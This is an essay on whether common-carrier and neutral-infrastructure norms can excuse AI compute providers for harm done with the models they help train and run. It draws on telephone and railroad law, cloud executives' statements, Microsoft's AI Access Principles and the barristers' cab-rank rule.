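# Common-Carrier and Neutral-Infrastructure Norms as a Defense for AI Compute Providers

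## What common carriers owe the public and what compute providers sell

A compute provider sells or rents the computing power that developers use to build and run AI. Most are cloud companies, such as Amazon Web Services, or chip sellers, such as Nvidia. Their largest customers include frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models. Suppose a cloud company rents one of these developers a training cluster, many thousands of specialized chips that work together on a single job, and the resulting model later helps someone do serious harm. The cloud company may answer that it had no more say over the model than a telephone company has over a call. This is the neutrality defense, the claim that a provider bears no blame for customers' uses because it serves everyone without judging use.

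A common carrier, such as a railroad or telephone company, carries goods, people or messages for the public and must serve anyone who makes a reasonable request. Public utility is a broader and looser term for a business that supplies something people can hardly do without, such as electricity or water, while the government supervises its prices and terms. Two legal obligations are common to both. The duty to serve requires a provider to accept customers on reasonable request, and nondiscrimination requires it to treat similar customers alike in access, price and quality. Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, treats them as two halves of a neutrality rule. Each is weak without the other, since a firm that had to accept every customer but could charge any price could still exclude some by charging them more than they would pay.

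### From innkeepers to telephone companies

English law recognized "common callings", trades practiced for the public at large. An innkeeper or ferryman who offered his services this way could not choose among travelers as a private host chooses guests. The U.S. Supreme Court took up the idea in 1877 in *Munn v. Illinois*. Illinois had capped what Chicago grain warehouses could charge for storage, and the owners objected that the cap took their property without due process of law. Chief Justice Waite answered that England had regulated ferries, carriers, cab drivers, bakers, millers and innkeepers, and fixed their maximum prices, for as long as anyone could remember. He took the principle from a treatise that Lord Chief Justice Hale had written some two centuries earlier, which held that property "affected with a public interest" is no longer purely private. An owner who puts property to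 such a use gives the public a stake in that use and must accept public control to the extent of that stake.

*Munn* was about what a legislature may do. The Chicago warehouses faced a price ceiling because Illinois had enacted one, and the Court's reasoning imposed no duty on a business that the legislature had not regulated.

In 1887 Congress passed the *Interstate Commerce Act*, which required all rail charges to be reasonable and just. A railroad could no longer charge one shipper more than another for a like service under similar circumstances, or give any person, company or town an undue preference. It had to print its rates, keep copies in every depot, and give ten days' public notice before raising them. Anyone injured by a violation could recover full damages and a lawyer's fee, and a new five-member commission heard complaints. The act did not require a railroad to open its tracks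 or terminals to a rival carrier, an exception that has some bearing on cloud companies that compete with their own customers.

The duty to serve has outlived most of that apparatus. Stout (2025), in *Common Carrier Reforms to Promote a Healthy Market in the Rail Industry*, a brief that argues for loosening the duty, explains that Congress deregulated much of the rail business in 1980 but kept the obligation to provide service "on reasonable request". Regulators and courts decide case by case what is reasonable. A railroad has some discretion over how it meets a request and need not commit unlimited resources, but it may not flatly refuse without good cause, even if the cargo is hazardous. The federal rail regulator recently ordered BNSF, the largest US freight railroad, to move millions of tons of a customer's coal that BNSF had not planned to carry. A trucking company, by contrast, can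 generally turn down any load it finds too dangerous, too unprofitable or too much trouble. Trucks and trains carry much of the same freight, so the difference comes almost entirely from the firm's legal status, not the service it provides.

Message carriers have a similar history. *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (Ramzanali, 2026), given before a US Senate subcommittee, dates it from 1846, when the company Samuel Morse formed to sell telegraph service adopted a rule of first come, first served, "without regard to sex, wealth, or station". New York put the principle into state law in 1848. Connecticut extended its telegraph law to telephones in 1879 by inserting the words "or telephone" after each mention of the telegraph. New York's version survives in the New York Laws section *Transmission of Dispatches* (2018), which requires telegraph and telephone companies to transmit anyone's dispatches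 impartially and in the order received, and to pay the sender one hundred dollars for each refusal.

Congress then extended the railroad scheme to wire and radio in the Communications Act of 1934. As the Sixth Circuit summarized in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), common carriers under Title II of that Act must charge just, reasonable and nondiscriminatory rates, let other carriers connect to their systems, and pay into a universal service fund. Companies outside Title II are regulated much more lightly, so the industry and its regulator have spent decades fighting over which companies it covers.

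### How a court recognizes a common carrier

The 1934 Act offers little help with that question because its definition of a common carrier is largely circular. In the 1970s the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. (the D.C. Circuit), had to supply a working test. The National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners (NARUC), which represents state regulators, had sued the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the Act, in two cases with the same name. The later case, *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. Federal Communications Commission* (1976), concerned cable television. The FCC had required cable operators to lease out some channel space, and it wanted to stop states from regulating the two-way data traffic that might run there. The Act leaves common carriage within a single state to that state, so the judges had to decide whether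 the leased space would be common carriage.

The court asked whether the operator would undertake "to carry for all people indifferently" and whether customers would "transmit intelligence of their own design and choosing". It answered yes to both, mainly because the FCC's own rules called for first-come, nondiscriminatory access, and it ruled against the FCC.

The opinion is useful for compute because it explains what indifferent service requires. A specialized carrier with few possible users still qualifies if it stands ready to serve all of them alike. A firm can be a carrier without a statute that makes it one, because serving indifferently in practice is enough. A firm that decides case by case whether to serve, and on what terms, is not a carrier. A carrier can charge schools and other noncommercial users less without losing its status. That status is determined separately for each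 activity, so the same firm can be a common carrier in one line of business and an ordinary seller in another.

### A duty in exchange for protection

A common carrier gives up the right to choose its customers and in return is protected from most legal claims over what those customers do. Justice Clarence Thomas described this exchange in a concurring opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Biden v. Knight First Amendment Inst. at Columbia Univ* (2021), a dispute about a president's Twitter account that the Court sent back for dismissal as moot. The Federalist reprinted the passage in *Read Clarence Thomas's Roadmap to Reining In Social Media Giants* (2021). Thomas wrote that governments have sometimes tied limits on a carrier's freedom to reject clients to "immunity from certain types of suits" or to rules that restrain its competitors. The cases below suggest he was right to say "sometimes",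 though his opinion is one justice's account and is not binding.

The clearest illustration is a defamation case. In 1969, Donald Jackson went on the radio in Buffalo, New York, every week and urged listeners to call two telephone numbers that played a recording accusing a local bishop, Leroy Anderson, of fathering children by women and girls in his church. Jackson leased the equipment that played the recording from the telephone company. Anderson brought the company a letter from the county welfare authorities stating that they had no record of him as an alleged father. The area manager listened to the recording, read the letter and indicated that he would try to get Jackson to stop. The messages continued, with new accusations, and Anderson sued the telephone company.

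An intermediate court sided with him in *Anderson v. New York Telephone Co*, reasoning that a company that did nothing after such a warning had recklessly disregarded whether the messages were true. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, reversed in *Anderson v. New York Tel. Co* (1974) and adopted Judge Witmer's dissent from the lower court's decision. Witmer first concluded that the telephone company had published nothing. Telegraph clerks take part in communicating a message because they read it and pass it on, whereas a telephone caller reaches the listener directly over a line the company merely supplies.

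Witmer then argued that the telephone company would also qualify for the privilege that courts had long given telegraph companies, which do publish. The privilege protects a company in exchange for its duty to accept messages. The sender can sue the company for refusing or delaying a message, and without the privilege the victim could sue it for delivering one. Witmer added that a company open to nearly all users shows no malice when it declines to silence one of them, and that investigating every complaint would make it a public censor.

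This protection, which lawyers often call conduit immunity, covers content or conduct that a provider merely transmits or hosts. *Anderson* shows most of its limits. Under the formula Witmer adopted, a utility loses the telegraph privilege if the sender had no right to send the message and the employee who transmitted it knew, or had reason to know, this. The older New York case he relied on instead required proof of malice or bad faith. Neither standard is easy to meet. The telephone company had heard the recording and seen the letter, but Witmer still considered this no more than an accusation and perhaps a reasonable suspicion. The carrier's corresponding duty to serve also extends only to "any legal use", as Judge Gabrielli's concurrence put it. Carriers remain liable for their own wrongs, as the damages clause of the 1887 Act shows.

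The telephone cases also offer weaker support to a firm whose customer does physical or financial damage, even if the firm is as passive as the telephone company was. Several of Witmer's reasons concern speech. Subscribers have a constitutional interest in using the telephone to speak on public matters, and a defamed bishop can reply in public and sue the speaker. Someone injured by a cyberattack has no comparable way to respond.

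Companies are also protected from liability without having a duty to serve everyone more often than the word "exchange" suggests. Gabrielli remarked that nobody would hold IBM liable for a libel typed on one of its leased typewriters, or Xerox for one copied on its machines, even if the companies had notice. Neither company was a utility, and either could have refused the customer. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, goes further. *Could Clarence Thomas Be Right About Twitter* (2021), a column in Verdict, points out that the law gives platforms substantial immunity without requiring them to carry anyone's material.

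A firm without a duty to serve may still have a defense, but a different one. The telephone company could argue that it had no choice but to serve the customer, while IBM could argue only that it took no part in the act. This second defense gets weaker as a lessor becomes more involved in what the customer is doing, and compute providers vary a good deal in how involved they are.

### What compute providers sell

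Ramzanali describes AI as a stack of four layers in which applications run on AI models, models run in cloud data centers, and data centers run on specialized chips. Compute providers supply the bottom two layers. Once a chip seller such as Nvidia sells its hardware, the buyer decides what to do with it. A cloud company keeps the hardware and rents out its use, by the hour or under contracts that run for years. It is more like a landlord, and can in practice end the service while the customer is still using it.

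Developers rent compute to train models and to run them. Training adjusts a model's internal values by processing enormous amounts of data until the model performs well. For a frontier model, this occupies a very large cluster for a long time. Inference is running the finished model each time a user sends it a request. A company that hosts inference is more directly involved in a user's misuse of the model than one that rented out the training cluster, perhaps a year earlier, because the host's own machines produce the harmful answer when the user asks for it.

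The amount of work the provider does also varies. With infrastructure as a service, the most basic level, the customer rents servers, storage and network equipment and brings its own software. With platform as a service, the provider adds databases, training tools and similar products, and with software as a service it sells a finished program. According to Ramzanali, the boundary between infrastructure and platform has blurred so far that market analysts often combine them. The big cloud companies also sell access to ready-made AI models, some their own and some from developers they have invested in. Gabrielli's typewriter analogy fits a bare server reasonably well, but it doesn't fit a hosted model, because the model writes the text itself.

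Few companies sell computing power. Amazon started the modern cloud business in 2006, Google followed in 2008 and Microsoft in 2010. Ramzanali reports that Amazon has 31 percent of worldwide cloud revenue, Microsoft 24 percent and Google's parent, Alphabet, 11 percent, and that the three run about 60 percent of the world's AI data centers. Oracle and IBM, the Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei, and AI specialists such as CoreWeave have smaller shares. Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, has also begun renting out computing power.

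These companies are also tied to their biggest customers in ways that telephone companies seldom were to callers. By Ramzanali's 2025 account, Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI, Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic, and Alphabet held about 14 percent of Anthropic while building competing models. The US Federal Trade Commission found that the deals between the cloud companies and these two developers variously involved equity, shares of revenue, exclusivity rights and commitments to spend on the investor's cloud. It also found that cloud companies gave such partners better prices, and that one had moved a startup back in the queue for scarce chips to supply a large AI developer.

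### Where the law places them

No common-carrier duty applies to cloud services in the United States. Ramzanali calls the market unregulated and proposes that Congress treat clouds somewhat like utilities. His is one of several proposals that have not become law. A cloud company may turn away a developer for any reason that general law, such as antitrust or civil rights law, does not forbid.

Under the NARUC test, a court would decide whether a compute provider is a common carrier by looking at how it does business. Rented servers easily meet the requirement that customers choose the content, because the customer supplies the data and the code. The requirement to serve customers indifferently is harder to meet, though a small business that opens an account online and pays the posted price gets something close to indifferent service. A frontier developer gets a private contract, with its own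 discounts and perhaps an investment attached, and the D.C. Circuit said that common carriers do not engage in such individualized dealing. Because the test applies to activities rather than whole companies, a cloud company could plausibly resemble a carrier in its retail business and fail the test in the deals that matter most for advanced AI.

Compute providers also cannot rely on the Communications Act for common-carrier status. Congress amended the Act in 1996 to separate a "telecommunications service", which carries a user's information between points the user picks "without change in the form or content", from an "information service", which offers a capability for storing, transforming, processing or retrieving information. Only a telecommunications service can bring common-carrier status under the Act. The distinction goes back to a 1980 FCC decision that separated basic telephone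 service from computer processing sold over telephone lines. Training a model thoroughly changes the form and content of the data, and customers pay for that change.

The Sixth Circuit's ruling of January 2, 2025 shows how narrow the carrier category has become. The FCC classified home broadband companies as common carriers in 2015 to impose net neutrality, the rule that they may not block or slow lawful traffic. It reversed itself in 2018 and again in 2024. Courts upheld the first two positions because precedent then required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so the Sixth Circuit interpreted the Act for itself. It concluded that broadband companies provide an information service, not common carriage, because they offer customers the capability to retrieve information stored elsewhere, and it set the 2024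 order aside. Telephone service still counts as common carriage because the telephone company only transmits what the speaker creates.

No one disputed that websites and other online services are information services. The judges described what such services do by quoting an FCC list that includes cloud computing and machine learning. If the company that runs the wire into a customer's house is not a common carrier under the Act, a company that rents out processors at the other end of the wire has a much weaker claim to be one. According to Law360's *In re* docket page, the full Sixth Circuit declined to rehear the case in March 2025, and the public interest groups that lost decided in August not to appeal to the Supreme Court.

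The ruling interprets one statute, and Congress could still pass another that imposes a duty to serve on cloud providers. The ruling also does not settle who is liable when a customer does harm. That depends on general liability law, which the Supreme Court has recently interpreted in providers' favor. But a compute provider that compares itself to the telephone company is claiming the protection of a status that current law does not give it, without bearing that status's main burden, the duty to serve.

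## The case for treating compute as neutral infrastructure

Cloud executives who defend neutrality have had little law to support them, so they have argued mostly from ethics and politics. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, made the case bluntly in 2019, when civil rights groups wanted Amazon to stop selling police forces Rekognition, a service that searches images and video for faces. Asked whether it was up to Amazon to see that customers used Rekognition accurately or ethically, he said, "That's not my decision to make," in an interview for the BBC's *Amazon's next big thing may redefine big*. He thought society should decide, through public debate and policy, where people may apply a technology. He compared machine learning to steel mills, whose steel is sometimes used in baby incubators and sometimes in guns.

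Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and later Amazon's chief executive, took a slightly different line. He told reporters in 2018 that customers "get to make decisions for how they want to use our platform", according to TechTarget's *AWS CEO Andy Jassy talks AI, on-premises moves*. He said AWS would offer guidance and suspend customers who broke its terms, but he wanted countries to write the rules. A year later, in Frontline's documentary interview *Andy Jassy*, he said AWS would cut off any customer, including governments, if there was documented proof of misuse.

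More recent statements tend to concern who gets served. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that "we don't pick winners" among AI developers, because that is not Nvidia's job. The same month, Google Cloud head Thomas Kurian explained in Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment* why Google sells access to its own AI chips to Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's. He said that a "platform player" sells its technology in as many ways as it can, and that most large AI labs buy some part of Google's. According to Digital Today, Matt Garman, who now runs AWS, said that it does not give itself an unfair advantage when its services compete with a partner's.

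A supplier can treat customers alike and still judge what they do. When Patel asked Huang whether selling advanced chips to China might help Chinese hackers, Huang judged the use and favored selling. He agreed that such attacks would be bad, but argued that China already had enough computing power to train dangerous models and that the United States gains when the world's developers build on American hardware. He did not say that customers' uses were none of a supplier's business.

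### Cannot know, should not judge, not to blame

A provider that calls itself neutral may mean that it cannot know what its customers are doing, that it should not judge what they do even when it knows, or that it is not to blame for the harm they cause. The last of these is the neutrality defense itself. Executives often conflate the three claims, but each can be true while the others are false. The New York telephone company that Bishop Anderson sued had listened to the recording and knew what it said, but the court still cleared the company. A provider can also be at fault for harm it did not know about, if it had an easy way to find out and chose not to.

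Vogels claimed that Amazon should not judge its customers. Jassy did not claim this, or at least not consistently. A company that will suspend a customer on documented proof has agreed to judge, and its excuse for not acting sooner is that it did not know. Jassy's position commits AWS to more than Vogels's does, and the excuse fails once someone produces the evidence.

### A product with many uses

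The most familiar argument for neutrality is that compute is general-purpose. The same server can store a hospital's records, run a payroll or help someone break into another system. Most customers do nothing harmful, and a seller usually can't tell at the time of sale which ones will, so restricting everyone to stop the few would do more harm than good. Matt Wood, who ran AI at AWS, made this argument in the 2018 AWS blog post *Some quick thoughts on the public discussion regarding facial recognition*. He wrote that the world would be very different if we had kept people from buying computers because someone could do harm with one. Jassy said much the same about servers, which criminals have used to break into systems and steal data.

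This is a good argument against a ban, and it supports the claim that a provider is not to blame merely for selling computing power. It is a much weaker defense of a sale to a particular customer. Few people hold a steel mill responsible for the existence of guns, but most would judge a mill differently if it kept supplying a workshop it knew was arming a gang.

Vogels's comparison to steel has other weak points. A cloud company keeps running the machines its customers use and can switch them off, whereas steel leaves the mill for good. Rekognition was also a poor example of a raw material, since Amazon had already built it to do one thing. A bare training cluster is closer to a raw material, but very few customers rent many thousands of chips for a single job, and their supplier has a fair idea of what they are making. Most of a cloud company's customers are harmless, but that is little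 evidence about the handful who train frontier models.

### Leaving the rules to governments

Vogels's own reason was political. People disagree about which uses of a technology are acceptable. An elected government has the authority to decide, and voters can remove it if it decides badly. A supplier has no such mandate, so it should obey the law and otherwise serve whoever pays.

Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, gave a more careful version in Stratechery's *Moderation in Infrastructure*, a set of interviews from March 2021. Technology companies had just cut off Donald Trump and the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol, and Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, had objected that legislators, not company managers, should set limits on speech. Collison thought a firm with customers in many countries should stay relatively neutral so that it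 does not displace each country's democratic oversight. Kurian, in the same series, called cloud "a global utility". He said that when a customer has broken no law and the case is debatable, "our default is don't take action", and Google then considers whether to change its published acceptable-use policy.

This argument supports the claim that providers should not judge, even if they know everything. The conclusion that they are not to blame also requires that governments have made rules for the use in question. Jassy conceded that they had not done so for facial recognition, called the demand for regulation fair, and wanted the federal government to act. Until it does, leaving the decision to society means in practice that each customer decides for itself.

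The providers have also gone beyond enforcing the law. The AWS policy that Wood quoted forbids activity that "may be harmful to others", which covers much more than illegal activity, and Jassy told Frontline that AWS would act against uses it thought were infringing civil liberties. Amazon stopped selling Rekognition to police in 2020, without waiting for Congress.

Jassy's reported conduct in 2026 is harder to classify. According to *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (Constantin, 2026), he told US officials that researchers had used Anthropic's Fable 5 model to obtain information for cyberattacks, and the government then ordered Anthropic to shut down two models. On a generous reading, he did what the argument recommends by taking his concern to the public authorities and leaving the decision to them. But somebody at Amazon first had to judge that the use was dangerous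 enough to report. Amazon is also one of Anthropic's main investors and suppliers and sells competing models, so it was not a disinterested utility.

### Privacy and what a provider can see

The claim that a provider cannot know what a customer is doing rests mainly on confidentiality. On this argument, the provider could find out only by looking inside the customer's data and software. Customers have a right to keep these private, contracts usually promise that they can, and many customers would leave a provider that looked. Confidentiality matters even more to an AI developer, because its training methods and finished models are trade secrets and its cloud company may be building a rival model. Strictly, these are reasons not to look rather than proof that a provider cannot know. If they are good reasons, the provider's ignorance is innocent, and it has some claim to be excused for what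 it did not see.

Microsoft tested that argument in 2025, after press reports that the Israeli military was using its technology in Gaza. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that two reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI services to harm people. It added that it "does not have visibility into how customers use our software" on their own machines, or into the Israeli defense ministry's work on other companies' clouds. In August, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's own cloud, and Microsoft ordered another review.

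The reviewers never opened the customer's files. They worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, as company president Brad Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025). These records showed that the ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of The Guardian's report, and Microsoft switched some services off. Smith also thanked the newspaper, because its sources had information that Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* adds that the company is tightening its review of national security customers before it signs contracts with them.

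This episode gives some support to both sides of the argument. Privacy hid the decisive facts until journalists found people willing to talk, but it hid only the content, and a provider's ordinary business records turned out to contain a good deal of information. Frontier training should be easier to notice than phone recordings, since a cloud company can see from its invoices who has rented how many chips and for how long. It cannot learn from them how capable the resulting model will be or what users will ask of it.

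Jassy relied on complaints to detect misuse, which is a weak substitute for checking. He told Frontline that AWS had received no reports of police misusing Rekognition, and he took this as evidence that there was little misuse. He also said he didn't think AWS knew how many police departments used it. His interviewer had spent time with a department that ignored AWS's advice to accept only matches with at least 99 percent confidence.

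Kurian raised a practical difficulty unrelated to privacy. When someone using an application built on Google's cloud breaks the rules, Google often cannot remove that user without shutting down the entire application, so it tells the customer who built the application to deal with the offender. Similarly, a cloud company that hosts an AI developer's chatbot cannot remove one abusive user, but the developer can. This is a sound reason to look to the developer first when a user misuses a model, but it does not apply when the concern is the developer itself.

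### The power of a supplier that judges

Collison also worried that when many businesses depend on a few suppliers, a supplier that decides which uses are acceptable governs those businesses without elections or a right of appeal. He recalled that reformers around 1900 feared private railways and telegraphs would not be neutral enough, and that much common-carrier law came out of that fear. He also distrusted decisions that companies make under pressure. In January 2021, one firm after another had acted within days, and he thought that rushing to follow one another in this way led to bad judgments and dangerous choke points.

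Collison was talking about speech and payments, and a developer that loses its cloud contract can still speak publicly. In other respects, the argument is stronger for compute. The three dominant cloud companies all sell their own models, so a refusal on safety grounds could also hurt a competitor, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the motive was safety or competition.

The argument is a serious reason for providers not to judge their customers, but it does not excuse the harm that follows, because the danger of refusing service does not make every sale innocent. It may also support more regulation than providers would like. If the problem is that a few firms have the power to exclude customers, a firm that promises to use that power sparingly still has it, and the natural remedy is a law that takes it away. Collison did not want to go that far. He thought it important that companies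 keep the right to withdraw service when events cross some line. That view is reasonable, but it means that a company can stop being neutral when it chooses.

### What consistent neutrality would require

A compute provider that asks to be excused because it serves everyone alike should be able to show that it does. At a minimum, it would publish its terms, including its prices, its rule for allocating scarce chips and its grounds for ending service, in enough detail for customers to predict how it will treat them. It would also supply rivals on the same terms as its own model-building teams, and it would have no favored customers. The last condition is the hardest to meet, given the private deals that frontier developers get.

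Nvidia comes closest to neutrality in its stated policy. "We allocate fairly," Huang said in February 2024 (Robison, 2024, *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply*). He told Patel more specifically that Nvidia sets a price and keeps to it when demand rises, never sells to the highest bidder, and fills orders first in, first out, except that it may pass over a customer whose data center isn't ready. That is very nearly a telegraph company's rule. When Nvidia announced a $100 billion investment in OpenAI, a spokesperson promised that every customer would remain a priority, "with or without any equity stake" (3DTested, *Nvidia promises its $100 billion OpenAI deal won't impact GPU supply*).

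These promises concern a queue that outsiders cannot inspect. Huang also told Patel that Nvidia would support an investment in OpenAI on a $30 billion scale because he deeply believed in the company and the world needed it to exist. He answers the charge of favoritism by saying that when he invests in one developer, he invests in all of them. Even if he does, he surely does not invest equally, and Nvidia's money helps decide which developers can afford to order chips.

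Cloud companies can show that they serve competitors. AWS is the primary training partner of Anthropic and has signed computing deals with OpenAI worth up to $100 billion, according to Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*. AWS also offers customers more than a hundred models, and Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models* that it does not intend to pick one developer over the other. But serving two large developers on individually negotiated terms is not the same as offering those terms to a small laboratory.

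Kurian openly said that Google benefits from selling its chips to outsiders. The sales keep the chips busy when Google's own users are asleep, and the extra volume gets Google better terms from its suppliers. This self-interest may well produce more equal treatment than principle would, at least while it lasts. But it is also open to a criticism that Microsoft's Brad Smith made about facial recognition, which Frontline's interviewer read to Jassy. Smith said that if a company will sell to anyone for any use, "the only principle you're following in practice is the pursuit of profit".

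### Microsoft's AI Access Principles

Microsoft has made the fullest attempt to put its obligations to AI developers in writing. In February 2024, it published eleven AI Access Principles (Microsoft, 2024). Smith, who wrote the announcement, compared the public cloud's role in generative AI to steel's role in skyscrapers, and described AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity and railroads.

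Microsoft promised to expand its AI data centers for developers large and small, whether or not they publish their models. It would let programs running on other companies' clouds call the models it hosts. Developers would be able to sell software to Azure customers directly, without paying for a place in Microsoft's marketplace. Customers would be able to export their data and move to another cloud. Microsoft also promised not to use non-public information from developers' work on Azure to compete with their models, which addresses the fear that a cloud provider will exploit its access to customers' confidential work. Its other commitments covered security, responsible AI, training in AI skills and the environment.

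These commitments cover much of the equal treatment of rivals, but little else that consistent neutrality requires. Microsoft did not promise to accept every developer, to charge similar customers similar prices or to allocate scarce chips by a published rule. It also made all eleven principles subject to "objective and effective standards" for obeying the law and protecting the public. That reservation is sensible, but it means Microsoft never promised to stop judging how customers use its services. Smith had already indicated this in 2021, when he told Stratechery that Microsoft would not be comfortable using Azure to host a social network that refused to moderate its content.

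Microsoft adopted the principles voluntarily, but it had its own reasons to do so. Antitrust regulators were examining its market power at the time, as Data Center Knowledge's *MWC 2024* (2024) noted. Smith pointed to a precedent from 2006, when Microsoft published similar principles for Windows after more than fifteen years of controversy and litigation. A member of the Federal Trade Commission told him then that the company could have avoided a lot of problems by doing so ten years earlier. Microsoft called the 2024 principles a self-regulatory initiative, but it did not say who would hear developers' complaints or what would happen if it violated them.

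Smith expected the principles to evolve, but Microsoft updated the announcement only once, a day later, to correct some figures about GitHub, its site for sharing software. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, which describes how the company now governs AI, starts from a separate, older set of principles. These include fairness, reliability and privacy, and they concern how Microsoft builds AI rather than whom it serves.

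The larger change in access came when Microsoft and OpenAI amended their contract in April 2026. Until then, Azure had exclusive rights among the big clouds to offer OpenAI's models. The amendment let OpenAI sell through other providers, Stratechery reported, and by October its models were on all three major American clouds, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026). For two years, Microsoft had held both its access principles and its exclusive rights. The two were compatible because Microsoft had promised developers access to Azure but had never promised other clouds access to OpenAI. Under the new agreement, OpenAI's products still go to Azure first.

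## The objection that compute providers are free to refuse

The simplest objection to the neutrality defense is that compute providers are free to refuse customers. People excuse a common carrier, such as the New York telephone company, for serving a harmful customer because the law forbids it to turn customers away. No law forbids a compute provider to turn a developer away, so it cannot use the same excuse. Microsoft, for example, bargained for priority in supplying OpenAI with compute.

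The argument is sound as far as it goes, leaving aside general limits on refusal such as antitrust law. A carrier's duty to serve has exceptions, so even a carrier cannot use that duty as an excuse when it could have refused and didn't. This qualifies the claim about carriers but does not help the compute provider.

A provider that is free to refuse customers cannot say that it had to sell, but losing that excuse does not prove blame. A hardware store may turn away almost anyone and does not claim that it had to sell, yet nobody holds it responsible for what a customer later does with a hammer. A provider may still say that it did not know what the customer was doing, that it took reasonable care, that it had no part in the act, or that the customer would have bought the same thing elsewhere. Each of these defenses depends on its own facts. But because the provider was free to refuse, the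 sale was its own decision, and people can reasonably ask it to explain that decision. Lawyers have argued for decades about how far that demand goes, since some of them may choose their clients and others may not.

### Barristers and the cab-rank rule

In England, barristers argue cases in court and solicitors do most other legal work. Solicitors may choose their clients. JURIST's *UK barristers call upon government to address climate crisis* (2023) explains that barristers must accept work in any area they practice in, even when they or the public find the case objectionable. Lawyers call this the cab-rank rule, after taxis that wait in line and take whoever comes next.

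Wendel writes in *Institutional and Individual Justification in Legal Ethics* (2006) that the rule aims to stop observers from inferring that a lawyer shares the guilt of a vicious client. He quotes a judge in the House of Lords case *Rondel v. Worsley*, who wrote that if counsel has to act for such a person, "no reasonable man could think the less of ..." for doing so. If counsel could pick and choose, his reputation might suffer, and the client might have great difficulty finding help. The passage contains both the neutrality defense, which depends on the duty to act, and the objection to it, which applies when there is no such duty.

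The rule exists mainly to protect the client. Without it, lawyers who feared blame might avoid accused rapists and terrorists, who would then face a hostile state alone. A developer that loses a cloud contract faces a commercial setback, which may be severe but is not comparable. Barristers are also constrained by separate professional rules against using wrongful means on a client's behalf, and in court by a judge and usually an opponent who is trying to win. There is no judge or opponent present when a developer trains a model on a rented cluster.

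The cab-rank rule also has many exceptions. A barrister may decline a case for lack of competence, a conflict of interest, a client who cannot pay, or a full schedule. Wendel reports a widespread belief that barristers mostly ignore the rule, and he cites research on barristers' clerks, who steer cases toward particular barristers. A cloud company short of chips would find the exceptions for price and lack of capacity the most convenient. If a provider could use them freely, outsiders would have trouble telling the customers it had to serve from the ones it wanted, and the excuse that it had no choice would lose much of its force.

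Some barristers now reject the moral premise of the cab-rank rule. In March 2023 more than 120 lawyers from the group Lawyers Are Responsible published a Declaration of Conscience. They promised to withhold their services from new fossil fuel projects and from "action against climate protesters exercising their democratic right of peaceful protest", according to the legal news site RollOnFriday. The rule did not bind the solicitors and academics who signed, but it did bind the barristers, some of whom reported themselves to their regulator, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers’ eco-declaration sparks cab-rank rule row*. The campaign group Plan B's *Leading lawyers refuse to prosecute Just Stop Oil* described the declaration as the first known collective act of civil disobedience by barristers. The Bar Council, which represents the profession, debated the rule on April 25, according to the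 barristers' magazine Counsel.

The declaration challenges the idea that an obligation to serve settles the question of blame. The International Bar Association's *Lawyers against the climate crisis* reported a fierce argument over whether barristers are allowed morals, including whether the rule gives them "a moral shield against criticism". If the signatories are right that it does not, then a common carrier's excuse is also weaker than the law makes it look, since a person can disobey and take the penalty. That standard seems too harsh as a general rule, because a profession or railroad that served only the causes it approved of would fail the people who most needed it. Still, an obligation excuses someone only to the extent that there are good reasons for having it.

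The chair of the Bar Council defended the rule and also warned barristers not to celebrate their clients' victories in public, since people might then associate them with their clients' causes. Cloud companies, by contrast, announce their largest AI customers as partners and advertise what those customers have built, which makes it harder to ask the public to draw no conclusions from the relationship.

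### Freedman, Tigar and the burden of justification

American lawyers are generally free to refuse clients unless a court appoints them, and even then they may ask to be excused if they find the client's goals repugnant enough. In a 1993 newspaper column titled "Must You Be the Devil's Advocate?", the legal ethicist Monroe Freedman called on Michael Tigar, a law professor and well-known trial lawyer, to explain publicly why he was representing John Demjanjuk, a reputed Nazi war criminal, in a deportation case. *In Defense of the Devil's Advocate* (Brown, 2016) recounts Freedman's view that the freedom to choose clients makes lawyers morally accountable for their choices, in the sense that they carry "a burden of public justification".

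Freedman did not say that Tigar had done wrong. A lawyer can meet a burden of justification, and Tigar gave his reasons in the same newspaper two weeks later. In 1995, as the court-appointed lawyer for one of the defendants in the Oklahoma City bombing, Tigar quoted the man who repaired his boots as saying that without lawyers anybody the police suspected would be "railroaded off to jail". Freedman and Tigar had first debated the subject some 25 years earlier, after Ralph Nader led protests against a Washington law firm that was defending General Motors in an environmental case.

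The dispute is about whether a lawyer owes such an explanation at all. Brown thinks lawyers don't, because publicly explaining why they took a client can damage their relationship with the client and the client's chance of a fair trial. He argues that other lawyers, with more distance from the case, should do the explaining, as members of the bar did when critics attacked the lawyers who represented Guantanamo detainees.

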